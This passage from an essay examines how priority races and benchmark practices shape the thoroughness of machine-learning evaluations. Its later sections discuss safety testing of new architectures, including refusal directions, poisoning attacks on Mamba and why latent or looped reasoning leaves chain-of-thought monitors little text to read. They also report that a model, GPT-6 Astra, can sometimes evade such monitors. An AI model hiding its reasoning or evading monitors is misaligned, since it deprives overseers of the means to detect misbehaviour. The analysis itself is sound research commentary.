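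LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any company could use it, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. Its main objection was that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical versions gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank as new votes came in.

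The figure of 11 points seems about right for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance moves a score by roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would be about 14 points too high. A 100-point gain from ten versions would require their scores to vary by about 65 points, far more than chance in the voting could produce, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this distinction and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

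But a version that wins more votes may not be better at anything else. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters, and in April 2025 the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that anyone could download. A reader who had used the original ranking to judge the downloadable model would have been misled, even if every vote was genuine.

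After the dispute, the operators planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model, they would call its score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This is the same remedy as retesting the winning variant. It works well on a site that constantly collects new votes, but most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions.

Google took the lead on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later. Singh and colleagues thought it unlikely that one company could take the lead twice in a week without testing several versions of its model at once. This isn't a priority race in the strict sense, because the companies were competing for attention rather than for credit for the same discovery.

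### Choosing the datasets

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much freedom authors gain from choosing their own datasets. Forecasting researchers predict values such as sales or traffic from past data, and usually test a new method on three to six datasets. Roque and colleagues ranked 13 forecasting methods, old and new, on 13 common datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best.

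In a comparison of 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, the choice of datasets could change which method looked best. Depending on which four of the 13 datasets were used, out of 715 possible combinations, six methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could reach the top three. With only three datasets, seven could come first and 12 could reach the top three. Informer, a neural network that ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, could look best on five well-chosen datasets. ETS, an older statistical method, ranked near the top much more consistently. Testing on six datasets instead of three lowered the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%.

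The study shows what authors could get away with, not what they actually do. Roque and colleagues also call any small, unrepresentative selection "cherry-picking", even an accidental one.

Deliberate cherry-picking takes extra time, because a team has to test its method on more datasets than it reports. Suppose a new method is no better than its rival, so that it wins on about half of all datasets. A team that keeps testing until it has four wins will need about eight datasets on average, which takes twice as long as running four chosen in advance. It will then report four wins out of four. A team in a race would therefore be more likely to choose a few datasets early and report the results on all of them. This gives a less reliable result but doesn't systematically favour the team's method, unless the team already knows which datasets suit it.

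*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selecting datasets can make a bad method look good. Its deliberately silly method for comparing two sequences of measurements discards the first quarter of each and compares the rest in the usual way. This is a bad idea on most datasets, but it beats the baseline on all 20 of a carefully chosen set. When an ordinary paper reports results on 20 datasets from a larger collection, readers can't tell whether the authors chose them before or after seeing the results.

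Even without cherry-picking, the ranking depends on which tasks a benchmark happens to contain. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues called this the "benchmark lottery". Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, tested how often it matters on ten public leaderboards from different areas of machine learning. Oh took pairs of models from the top 20 and checked whether the one with the better average met three conditions:

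- Its lead was more than a fifth as large as the typical variation in the lead from task to task.
- It won on more than 60% of the tasks.
- It stayed ahead if somebody removed the most favourable fifth of the tasks.

In more than half of the pairs, the better model failed at least one condition. On a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects, using all of them instead of seven hardly changed the failure rate. The better model's lead can be real even if it fails a condition, since being much better at a few things can raise its average. But a reader who sees "state of the art" in an abstract will probably assume a broader lead.

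Some evidence suggests that large developers don't choose their benchmarks very selectively. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities from nine benchmarks that developers seemed to optimise for, and again from ten that they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and it is weak evidence about small teams announcing a new method.

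### Questions the model has already seen

If a model has trained on the test questions, it can score well by remembering the answers. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right instead of 70%. Its score rises by three points, which is more than most of the gains above. Running more seeds won't reveal the problem, because the training data for every run contains the same answers.

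Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, report that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra went from 74.4% to 89.0% on a programming test after being trained on it once. This is contamination, which together with cherry-picking and misreporting accounts for most of the 44 questionable practices they list. They consider eight of their ten kinds of contamination plausibly accidental, compared with five of their ten kinds of cherry-picking. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, which includes benchmark questions that people have discussed online. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports that 38.2% of the benchmarks it reviewed reuse questions from older benchmarks or human exams.

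Checking a large training set for test questions is slow, so a hurried team might well skip it. But many teams build on a model from a company that keeps its training data secret, so they couldn't check no matter how much time they had.

In a milder form of this problem, the model never sees the test questions but its developers see the scores. Each time a team adjusts a setting in response to a test result, it fits the method a little more closely to those questions. Leech and colleagues add that a whole field can do this over several years, because each new paper starts from designs that did well on the same test. One defence is the Ladder, a rule that a leaderboard gives new feedback only when a submission sets a record. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several rankings, such as one for accuracy and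 one for cost, because many more submissions can then come first in at least one of them.

Leech and colleagues' other examples show how many choices an author has. Someone who trained the same image classifier with 10,000 different seeds and kept the best one could claim a gain of 1.82%. One language model scored about 30% lower on a well-known test with one set of testing software than with two others because of tiny differences in question formatting. Leech and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show how common any of this is. They blame the commercial value of high scores and a system in which authors evaluate their own methods and can rarely publish negative results. These incentives would tempt authors even if they had no competitors.

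### Whether crowded topics use fewer benchmarks

Researchers complained about narrow testing long before preprints sped up priority races. In 1992, the editor of the journal *Machine Learning* objected that researchers tested on the same standard datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quoted this objection to show that the problem had persisted, and it probably continues today. *AgentExpt* (2025) used an automated system to collect the datasets and baselines from 108,825 AI papers, and its totals average three datasets per paper.

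Old datasets can remain popular after researchers have found serious flaws in them. Ritzert examined a group of small graph datasets with known problems, including test data that leaks into training. Of the 2025 conference papers that used any of the five dataset groups he tracked, 42.4% used this one, and its share had been growing. On one dataset in the group, the links between items hardly matter. In 57.3% of the papers that used it, no graph method matched the best published score for an ordinary neural network that ignores the links. A gain on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that a new method uses links well.

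Haste might partly explain why teams test on popular old datasets, since these come with dozens of published baseline scores that a team can copy into its table without running anything. But habit and reviewers' expectations would also lead teams to choose them. In research on recommending films or products, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that researchers choose datasets based on their popularity and the needs of the research topic.

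Authors working on fast-moving topics may have more benchmarks to choose from. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) counted 69 papers on benchmarks for language models in the first eight months of 2022 and 5,734 in the same months of 2026. Having more benchmarks makes it easier to find a flattering one, but it could also lead authors to test more widely. Nobody seems to have compared crowded topics with quiet ones to find out which happens.

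### The case for shared benchmarks

Most of these problems would be worse if every team designed its own test. In Roque and colleagues' study, almost half of the forecasting methods could look best if their authors chose which four datasets to report, but only one could if everyone had to report all 13. A fixed test takes that choice away from authors, including those who would have been biased without noticing.

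Shared benchmarks are especially useful for judging papers written in a hurry. The questions, scoring software and earlier results already exist, so a team can test its method in a day or two, and readers can compare the result with hundreds of others. These comparisons also help expose weak baselines. Xu and colleagues could estimate the effect of luck on SWE-bench Verified only because every entry had attempted the same 500 tasks and the results for each task were public, so they couldn't have done the same for 173 private tests.

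A shared benchmark can also make races more intense, because every team can see the score to beat and knows that others are trying to beat it. Teams can still report the best of 20 variants, and the longer a test is public, the more likely it is that models have trained on it. Benchmark developers can reduce these problems by keeping some questions secret or replacing them regularly, although small differences between the top models will still be partly due to luck.

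## What changes in rules and tools show

Shared benchmarks can intensify a priority race, but journals and conferences can ease one by reducing the penalty for publishing second. If racing makes authors skip checks, papers should become more thorough when that penalty falls. Biology journals and machine-learning conferences have both tried reducing it, but almost nobody has measured the effect.

### Scoop protection in biology

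The biology journal eLife has long offered scoop protection. Marder (2017), in *Beyond scoops to best practices*, explained that its editors don't mark a paper down because a similar one came out a few weeks or months earlier. One of her reasons was that many scientists know a colleague who rushed into print without the necessary controls for fear of being scooped. Controls in biology serve much the same purpose as baselines and ablations in machine learning. According to *Publishing in the time of COVID-19*, eLife made clear in 2020 that the policy also covers competing preprints, so that authors wouldn't feel pressed to post their own too early.

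PLOS Biology, a journal from the non-profit publisher PLOS, announced in *The importance of being second* (2018) that a scooped team has six months from the rival's paper or preprint to submit its own. Its editors hoped authors would use the time to support their results fully. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020 (*making strides in research reporting*, 2021). Until then, most of them had protected authors only from the day they submitted, which helps a team whose paper is already with reviewers but not a team still running experiments, which might cut some to submit sooner. Review Commons, a service that reviews biology manuscripts before they go to a journal, later agreed on a uniform four-month period with 17 journals.

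There is good reason to expect these policies to work. Hill and Stein found that scooped papers in structural biology lose citations mostly because they end up in lesser journals, and editors can change that. But a single journal can't do much, because a team that hopes to publish in *Nature* still has to come first, regardless of PLOS Biology's policy.

Nobody seems to have measured whether scoop protection makes papers more thorough. PLOS's *The importance of being second*, a later blog post with the same title as the 2018 announcement, reports that the scooped studies PLOS Biology considered were thorough and of high quality, but this is the editors' impression, without figures or a comparison with other papers. *Fifteen years in, what next for PLOS Biology?* stated that the policy relieved the pressure to publish first, but it appeared in the year the policy began, too soon for anyone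 to know. *Sometimes you’re the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* describes one case, in which PLOS Biology accepted Jacob Corn's paper after Jin-Soo Kim's team had scooped it. The policy can evidently help a scooped paper get published, but this one case can't show whether Corn's team ran more experiments because of it.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Scoop protection led to larger samples in Tiokhin's simulation, though he told Lab Manager's *how to foster innovation in science* that it is "no panacea". In the survey experiment in Hill and Stein's *Competition and Quality in Science*, a likely rival reduced planned checks by only 3.4%. Removing that threat entirely might therefore restore only a few percent of the checks, which a before-and-after study of one journal could easily miss.

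### What the machine-learning conferences protect

Machine-learning conferences have their own form of scoop protection, the rules on contemporaneous work. NeurIPS (2026) barred reviewers from rejecting a submission because of how it compared with a competing paper that appeared online after 1 March 2026. Authors still had to cite and discuss such papers, and to compare their results with them where feasible. The rule did not cover papers that had influenced the submission, whenever they appeared.

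The three big conferences differ most in how they treat a preprint that no journal or conference has accepted:

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected period before the deadline | 66 days | Two months | Two months |
| Older preprint without peer review | Counts like any other paper | Depends on the custom of the subfield | Authors need not compare with it |
| Experiments against a protected rival | Expected where feasible | Not required | Not required |

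ICML doesn't even require authors to discuss work from the protected period, unless it is their own. ICLR went furthest, telling reviewers that authors could be excused for not knowing about papers that exist only on arXiv, and that a missing comparison with one was no basis for rejection. This applied even if the preprint was a year old.

ICML and ICLR allow authors to leave out comparisons with a rival's new method, which could make evaluation less thorough because that method is often the best available baseline. NeurIPS asks for the comparison but won't reject a paper because its method does worse, which seems better for readers.

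The conference rules also give a scooped team less time than PLOS does, because they count backwards from a deadline, while PLOS counts forward from the rival's paper. Suppose a rival posts a preprint on 10 March 2026. A team that submits to NeurIPS on 6 May is protected, but if it takes until the autumn to run better baselines, a rule like NeurIPS's no longer protects it. PLOS's policy would give the same team until 10 September. A scooped machine-learning team therefore has a reason to hurry to meet the next deadline, unless that conference ignores arXiv papers as ICLR did.

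All three conferences protect acceptance, but they can't make other researchers read the second paper or cite it. How much this matters depends on how much of a team's credit comes from being accepted. Take the invented team from the formal models, which has a 50% chance each month of losing to a rival and gets 40% of the credit if it comes second. Suppose a conference rule restores all the credit that depends on acceptance and none of the rest:

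| Part of the credit that depends on acceptance | Credit for coming second | Post now | Wait one month | Wait three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| A quarter | 55% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Half | 70% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

If half of the credit depends on acceptance, the rule leads the team to do all three months of work. If none does, the team posts at once, as before. The table favors the rule because it assumes that the team never falls outside the protected period. A doctoral student who needs accepted papers to graduate is probably near the bottom row, and a company that wants attention for its new architecture is near the top.

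No conference seems to have published data on whether its rule changed what authors test. NeurIPS's fixed date would let researchers compare teams whose rival's paper appeared in the last week of February with teams whose rival's paper appeared in the first week of March. If protection lets authors be more careful, the second group should add more experiments before submitting. NeurIPS would have to supply the data, though, because it makes rejected papers public only if their authors agree.

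### Preprint bans, checklists and code

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) organises the conferences on natural language processing. Until January 2024, it barred authors from posting preprints under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until the decisions. Anyone who feared a rival had to post a month early or wait several months. Ending the rule gave those teams an extra month to work before posting. The change was an unplanned test of whether racing leads teams to skip experiments. If it does, first versions of preprints should have become more complete in 2024, but nobody seems to have checked.

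Before-and-after data exists for the release of code. In 2019 NeurIPS began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), who worked on the conference's reproducibility programme, reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that about three-quarters of accepted papers linked to code that year, up from about half the year before. In the sample of 2025 papers that Iversen and colleagues examined, the share was 87%. Releasing code was already becoming more common, so the policy may not deserve all the credit. But the change happened while the field was getting more crowded and no one had reduced the penalty for publishing second, so asking researchers directly for something can work even while they are still racing to publish first.

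Mild requests probably achieve less than firm requirements. NeurIPS authors must fill in a checklist on reproducibility and ethics, but NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. An author who has no time to run extra seeds can therefore just say so, which at least warns the reader. NeurIPS also stops authors from uploading a revised paper while they answer reviewers, to spare them a rushed rewrite. ICLR allows revisions during the discussion, and *AblationBench* found that many ICLR authors supplied missing ablations on request. The NeurIPS rule could mean that fewer of these experiments reach the paper.

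In 2026 NeurIPS also asked authors to say what kind of contribution they were making. One option was a high-risk idea with only preliminary results, and another was a negative result. Both could reduce the pressure to exaggerate. For example, a team with an unusual architecture can present it as a first attempt without implying that it beats every alternative. NeurIPS expected a high standard for negative results, which is sensible because large rewards for them led to smaller samples in Tiokhin's simulation. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many papers of either kind it accepted.

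Some computing conferences offer a gentler incentive by awarding badges to papers whose code and data a committee has checked. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites a study that found no general link between this checking and how much attention a paper received, although badges for making the material available were associated with better long-term access to it. If a badge brings no extra attention, a team racing to publish first has little reason to spend a week earning one.

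López-Moreno and colleagues also describe a change in the opposite direction. Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results and linked papers to code, disappeared in mid-2025, and some of its tables are permanently lost. Authors now have one fewer place to look for a baseline's best published score. Ritzert found fewer understated baselines where somebody maintained a public leaderboard, so understated baselines may have become more common since the site disappeared, for a reason unrelated to competition between researchers.

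### Limits on quantity, and rewards for correction

Other reforms target the number of papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the conference's programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, objected to authors who submit many small variations on one theme, a habit that generative AI makes worse. ICML now treats all of an author's submissions to the same conference as prior work. Authors must cite and discuss their related submissions in each paper and attach anonymous copies for the reviewers. Breaking the rule can lead to the rejection of every paper by any of the authors, so professors have a strong reason to check what their students submit.

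ICML's rule addresses the pressure to publish more, and it could also affect races. A team that wants to claim an idea quickly might publish a small piece of it now and the baselines later. The rule makes that harder within one conference, but the team can still post the small piece on arXiv.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee complained that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers, STOC lists submissions publicly under their authors' names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The public list held 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the roughly 800 in each of the previous two years. Submissions therefore rose despite the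 limit, though they might have risen more without it.

More papers also mean less scrutiny for each. ICLR (2026) had 19,525 submissions and 18,054 reviewers, who wrote about four reviews each. Raffel (2026) reports in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that NeurIPS received around 40,000 submissions in 2026, up from about 20,000 the year before, though *Position* puts the earlier total at over 27,000. The NeurIPS reproducibility track accepted 16 papers.

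The refutations track that *Position* proposes would reward people who correct published work. In one of its examples, the inventors of a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, claimed that it beat a widely used one. A researcher then found that they had tuned the older optimizer badly, but he described this only on Twitter because, he said, the research community wouldn't value a paper about it. Even published corrections can go unnoticed. *Position* mentions a critique that has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticizes. A prestigious track might encourage researchers to publish corrections, but it's less clear that it would get those corrections noticed. No large machine-learning conference has tried one, so there are no results to report.

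### AI agents make both checks and thin papers cheaper

New tools could change how thoroughly authors test a method even if the rules stay the same. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

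Much of a careful evaluation is work like this, including starting extra seeds, watching for crashes, collecting scores and trying another 20 settings on the baseline. Suppose the missing checks for a paper come to ten three-hour tasks, and an agent completes 46% of them. If a person spends half an hour checking each result and does the failed tasks by hand, the work falls from 30 hours to about 21. The machine time stays the same, because an agent can't make a two-day training run finish sooner, so agents help most with small models, where people's time is the main constraint, and much less with large architectures. Few university groups could pay for as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher used, which was $2,400 a day at list prices, or nearly $50,000 in a month of working days.

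The same agents can also write thin papers. Raffel gave a coding agent a few existing papers and a general outline of how research works. After a few hours on one machine, it produced a plausible workshop submission. He reports that more elaborate systems have had papers accepted at reputable conferences.

Unreliable agents probably help thinly evaluated papers more than thorough ones. Suppose an agent succeeds at each task 46% of the time, independently. If a team has it try five new ideas, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. If the team has it run five checks on one idea, the chance that it completes all five is about 2%. People can finish the checks the agent fails to complete, but a team racing a rival may not wait for them. This advantage should shrink as agents improve, since an agent with 95% reliability would complete all five checks about 77% of the time.

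Authors can spend the hours that agents save them on more baselines or on a second paper, and someone could find out which they choose by counting baselines and papers. Submission numbers suggest that many choose the second paper, but those numbers don't show what the papers contain.

Conferences could use the same tools to encourage more thorough evaluation. ICML planned to let authors get feedback on their drafts from an advanced reasoning model until a few days before the 2026 deadline. Such a model could point out a missing ablation in time for them to run a small one. Raffel suggests a conference without submissions, where a committee invites people whose work from the past year or so has proved important. A team would then gain little from posting a month before its rival, and others would have had time to re-run its experiments before the committee chose.

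### A race in mathematics that left the check intact

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant can be calculated with a modest number of additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the permanent cannot, because the number of steps it requires grows too fast as the table gets larger.

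Two companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Nobody outside the companies knows whether either hurried to be first. But both released versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so the proofs had to pass the same test, hurried or not. Haste could still have affected how clearly the companies explained their proofs, which Lean doesn't check. People also have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, though this is far less work than checking the proof.

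Some parts of a machine-learning paper could go through a similar check:

| Part of the evaluation | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|
| The scores in the table follow from the model's saved answers | Yes, in seconds |
| The released code produces those answers | Yes, if somebody pays to run it again |
| The training data contains no test questions | Partly, if the data is public, though reworded questions are hard to find |
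| The baseline got as much tuning as the new method | Only if the team logged every run |
| The paper reports every benchmark the team tried | Only if the team logged every run |
| The benchmark measures the ability in the title | No |
| The authors looked for the failures that matter | No |

The first two rows cover errors in what authors reported, but most of the problems in the audits and re-runs were things authors had left out, such as a well-tuned baseline or a benchmark on which the method did badly. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step because the conclusion no longer follows, whereas every number in a machine-learning paper can be correct even if the paper lacks a baseline.

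Conferences could make some omissions detectable by requiring a complete, automatic log of training runs from the start of a project. A program could then count how many settings the team tried for each method. This rule would be hard to enforce, since a team could run its early experiments on another machine. A log also can't reveal an experiment that nobody thought to run, such as the comparison with an ordinary transformer that was missing from the paper on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

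## Judging whether a new architecture is capable or safe

Programs can't yet detect most of what a first paper leaves out, so readers have to decide for themselves how much an incomplete evaluation matters. Marking the new architecture down is right if the missing experiments would have shrunk its gain, but some missing experiments would have enlarged it. Safety has to be tested separately, because a design that scores well can still break the methods people use to keep a model under control.

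### How a small test can hide ability

Overstated gains are the more familiar error. A weak baseline makes a new method look better than it is, and reporting the best of several variants inflates the gain further because the best score is partly luck. Readers are usually right to discount the headline gain in a first paper.

The opposite error happens because a new architecture has to compete with a design that thousands of people have spent years improving. The usual settings, training recipes and software all suit the transformer. A small team that borrows them for a new design may be testing it under the wrong conditions, and probably at too small a size. Suppose the two designs would score like this at three training budgets:

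| Computing power for training | Ordinary design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 60 | 56 |
| 4 units | 66 | 65 |
| 16 units | 69 | 72 |

A team with a budget of only four units will find its design one point behind, and may report a disappointing result or, more likely, never publish. Results at several sizes are worth more than one result at the largest size the team could manage, because a reader who sees both of the smaller budgets can notice the gap narrowing from four points to one. A larger size can also work against a new design, as Zhao and colleagues found with a modification that was unstable in their larger model.

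Diffusion language models took years to become competitive. A standard language model writes one token at a time, from left to right. Most diffusion language models start with fully masked text and fill in the blanks over several rounds, often many tokens at once. Researchers worked on the idea for years before LLaDA and Dream, two 2025 models with seven to eight billion parameters, performed about as well as standard models while producing text faster, according to *Beyond Token Positions* (2026). Judging the approach by its early, small versions would have underestimated it.

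*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) shows one way this can happen. Vicentino trained a standard model and a diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories, using the same hardware and 20,000 training steps for each. Each model read the whole collection about six and a half times. By step 14,000 the standard model had begun to overfit, memorising its training text at the expense of its performance on new text. The diffusion model learned more slowly and was still improving at step 20,000.

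This comparison gave both designs equal data and computing power, which meets most of the requirements for a matched baseline, but a score taken at any single step would have favoured one of them. Around step 14,000, the standard model was near its best and the diffusion model wasn't. At step 20,000, the standard model was past its best. A fairer test would train each design until it stops improving, but that takes more computing power, and how much more is hard to know in advance. The experiment was also tiny, and a model that is still improving may soon stop, so the results don't show that diffusion would have won.

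Which model looks better also depends on the measure. In Vicentino's sample of 1,000 texts from each model, 99.8% of the standard model's stories began with the same word. The diffusion model's stories were more varied, with 93.4% opening with a unique five-word sequence, but they contained occasional grammatical mistakes. A fluency benchmark would favour the standard model and a variety benchmark would favour the diffusion model, so a team with time for only one could reach either conclusion.

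ICLR rejected Mamba partly because the paper lacked certain tests. Other researchers later built on it widely, and it did better than its first evaluation could show. Such cases are hard to count because most designs that look poor in a small test are never published.

### Whether first papers test safety at all

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers proposing architectures include a safety test. The closest audit is *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measures the share of research that focuses on safety or ethics, based largely on abstracts. A paper on a new attention layer with one safety test near the end would probably not count, so the audit doesn't show how common such tests are.

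The few cases described earlier suggest that such tests are rare. The first papers on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's sparse attention report accuracy and speed. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model can only solve Sudokus and coloured-grid puzzles, so there is little to test for safety.

Conferences don't press authors to assess the safety of a new architecture. *BayesJudge* (2026) reproduces a checklist that asks authors whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer that the question doesn't apply, and the guidelines say that many papers don't need safeguards. That is reasonable for a statistics paper like *BayesJudge*. But because the question concerns the release of a risky model, a team that publishes a new design and trains only a small example of it can truthfully say that the example is harmless, even if other people later build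 large models on the same design.

A first paper on a new architecture can sensibly leave out the standard safety tests. Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in fine-tuning, and first papers often stop before that stage. An untuned model would do badly on a refusal test whatever its architecture. It would be more useful for a first paper to report whether the new design keeps the properties that existing safety methods rely on. Almost any team could do part of this without running an experiment, for instance by stating whether the model still writes out its reasoning.

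Early safety tests can also underestimate the risks of a new design, because a weak model may try harmful tasks but fail at them. Suppose testers give a small early version 100 harmful tasks, and it refuses 40, fails at 50 and completes 10. A larger version refuses the same 40, fails at 10 and completes 50. The refusal rate hasn't changed, but the larger version completes five times as many harmful tasks.

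*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examined this problem in eight models that operate a phone for the user, at 684 moments when safety was at stake. General skill at using a phone correlated strongly with avoiding failure at those moments (0.91, where 1 is a perfect match), but only weakly (0.24) with a conditional score that tries to separate choosing a safe action from being able to act at all. With eight models, the weaker correlation is hard to tell from none. If the same holds for new architectures, a small, lightly tuned design will look both less capable and safer than its later versions.

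### Running existing safety tests on other designs

Researchers have begun to evaluate architectures that other people developed, but this work comes late. About two years after Mamba appeared, *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) still described the robustness of such models as "largely unexplored", with no benchmark designed to test it. By then, developers had already put Mamba-type layers into large models.

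A transformer's state at each token is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers found that a single direction in that space largely governs whether the model refuses a request, and some safety tools now depend on it. For example, a detector can flag a prompt as harmful when the model's state lies far along that direction. Mamba and similar designs, called state-space models, don't use attention, so the direction might not exist in them or might be somewhere else.

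Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied four families of model: transformers, state-space models, other recurrent models and hybrids. They found that a single rotation lines up one model's internal space with another's. Because a rotation can't stretch or bend a space, a good match means that the two models arrange the concepts being compared in the same way. A safeguard that used the refusal direction made all four families harder to misuse.

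Bosco and Srinivasan also transferred a direction for detecting harmful prompts from Llama, a transformer, to Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model for which they had only a few labelled examples. The transferred direction caught 11.4 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than a detector trained on those examples alone, with both set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. They conclude that such tools don't need rebuilding for a new architecture, but that someone must re-estimate the direction where that architecture writes to its state. Researchers therefore can't simply copy a safety result from a transformer into a paper about a different design.

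When a model writes from left to right, safety training can do a lot by shaping the start of the answer, since an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Diffusion models fill in text out of order and have no such natural starting point, so several teams have designed safety training specifically for them. The method in *Beyond Token Positions* works on the successive rounds of filling in. It made LLaDA and Dream safer in most of the tests without retraining them or making them noticeably less useful.

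In the plainest test in *TrustLDM* (2026), every diffusion model gave harmful answers at most 3% of the time. The rates rose in the paper's harder tests, so a low rate in a plain test is weak evidence of how a model behaves when somebody tries to get round its safety training. The paper also reports that the number of tokens a diffusion model fills in as one block had little effect on safety.

### When a model reasons without text

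Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can read this text for signs of cheating or deception. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why this works. On some hard tasks a model can't succeed without writing its reasoning down, so a plan that takes a lot of reasoning should be at least partly visible in the text. On easier tasks a model often writes its reasoning down even though it doesn't have to. The text can be useful even if it is incomplete, because a monitor needs only enough of it to notice something wrong.

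Some new architectures weaken both reasons. In latent reasoning, the model does its intermediate work in lists of numbers that it never turns into words, which takes less compute. In looped language models, the same layers run several times before the model produces its next word, much like the refinement loop in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. A model that can do more work between words needs fewer words for a hard task. This leaves less text, or none, for a monitor to read, even if the model is no more deceptive than before.

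Suppose a test question comes with a note that leaks the answer, B, and a model uses it. A model that reasons in text might write that the note gives B and then choose B, which a monitor can catch. A latent-reasoning model just answers B. If researchers ran a standard text monitor on the second model for a first paper, it might raise no alarms, and a careless reader could mistake this for good behaviour.

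Text-based and latent reasoning models are hard to compare because the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends on how often a model uses the leaked answer. If a monitor catches 80% of the cases in which a model uses the leak and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, its alarms are correct 92% of the time for a model that uses the leak on 60% of questions, but only 47% of the time for a model that uses it on 10%. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) therefore compares the two kinds of model across a range of such rates. It also distinguishes monitorability, whether an observer can detect a property from a model's outputs, from faithfulness, whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision.

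The early evidence on looped models is limited but not reassuring. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a September 2026 post that, according to its title, found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones "in a setting".

Researchers may be able to monitor a model's internal states instead of its written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* describes work by Ramjee (2026), who trained a detector on the internal states of a latent-reasoning model with a deliberately planted flaw. The detector flagged the misaligned reasoning even when the model's output looked fine. Other researchers translate the internal states back into words. These methods are promising, but a planted flaw is easier to find than an unknown one, and each new architecture will probably need its own version of these tools.

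Written reasoning is an imperfect safeguard even in models that produce it. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model was also more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI still relies on written reasoning, and lists monitoring of chains of thought among its protections for the internal use of Astra and similar models. An architecture that reasoned without text would remove that protection, though the loss is arguably smaller than it seems because the text was already becoming less reliable. Benchmark results would not show the loss.

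### Commercial release races

Public debate about AI companies "racing" is usually about release races, in which companies compete to release products first, rather than priority races. A company can win a release race without publishing any method, and the company that comes second can still sell its product. Companies test the finished model for accuracy and safety, and usually don't need to show which component improved the results. Evidence that a company shortened its safety tests therefore doesn't show that authors cut ablations from their papers.

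In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which used to allow months for safety testing, now gave testers only days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that GPT-4 had received six months of testing in 2023 and that a current tester called the new schedule "reckless". It blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI. The testers' accounts are good evidence that the schedule shrank, but weaker evidence that testing became less thorough, since a company that has automated its tests can run more of them in less time.

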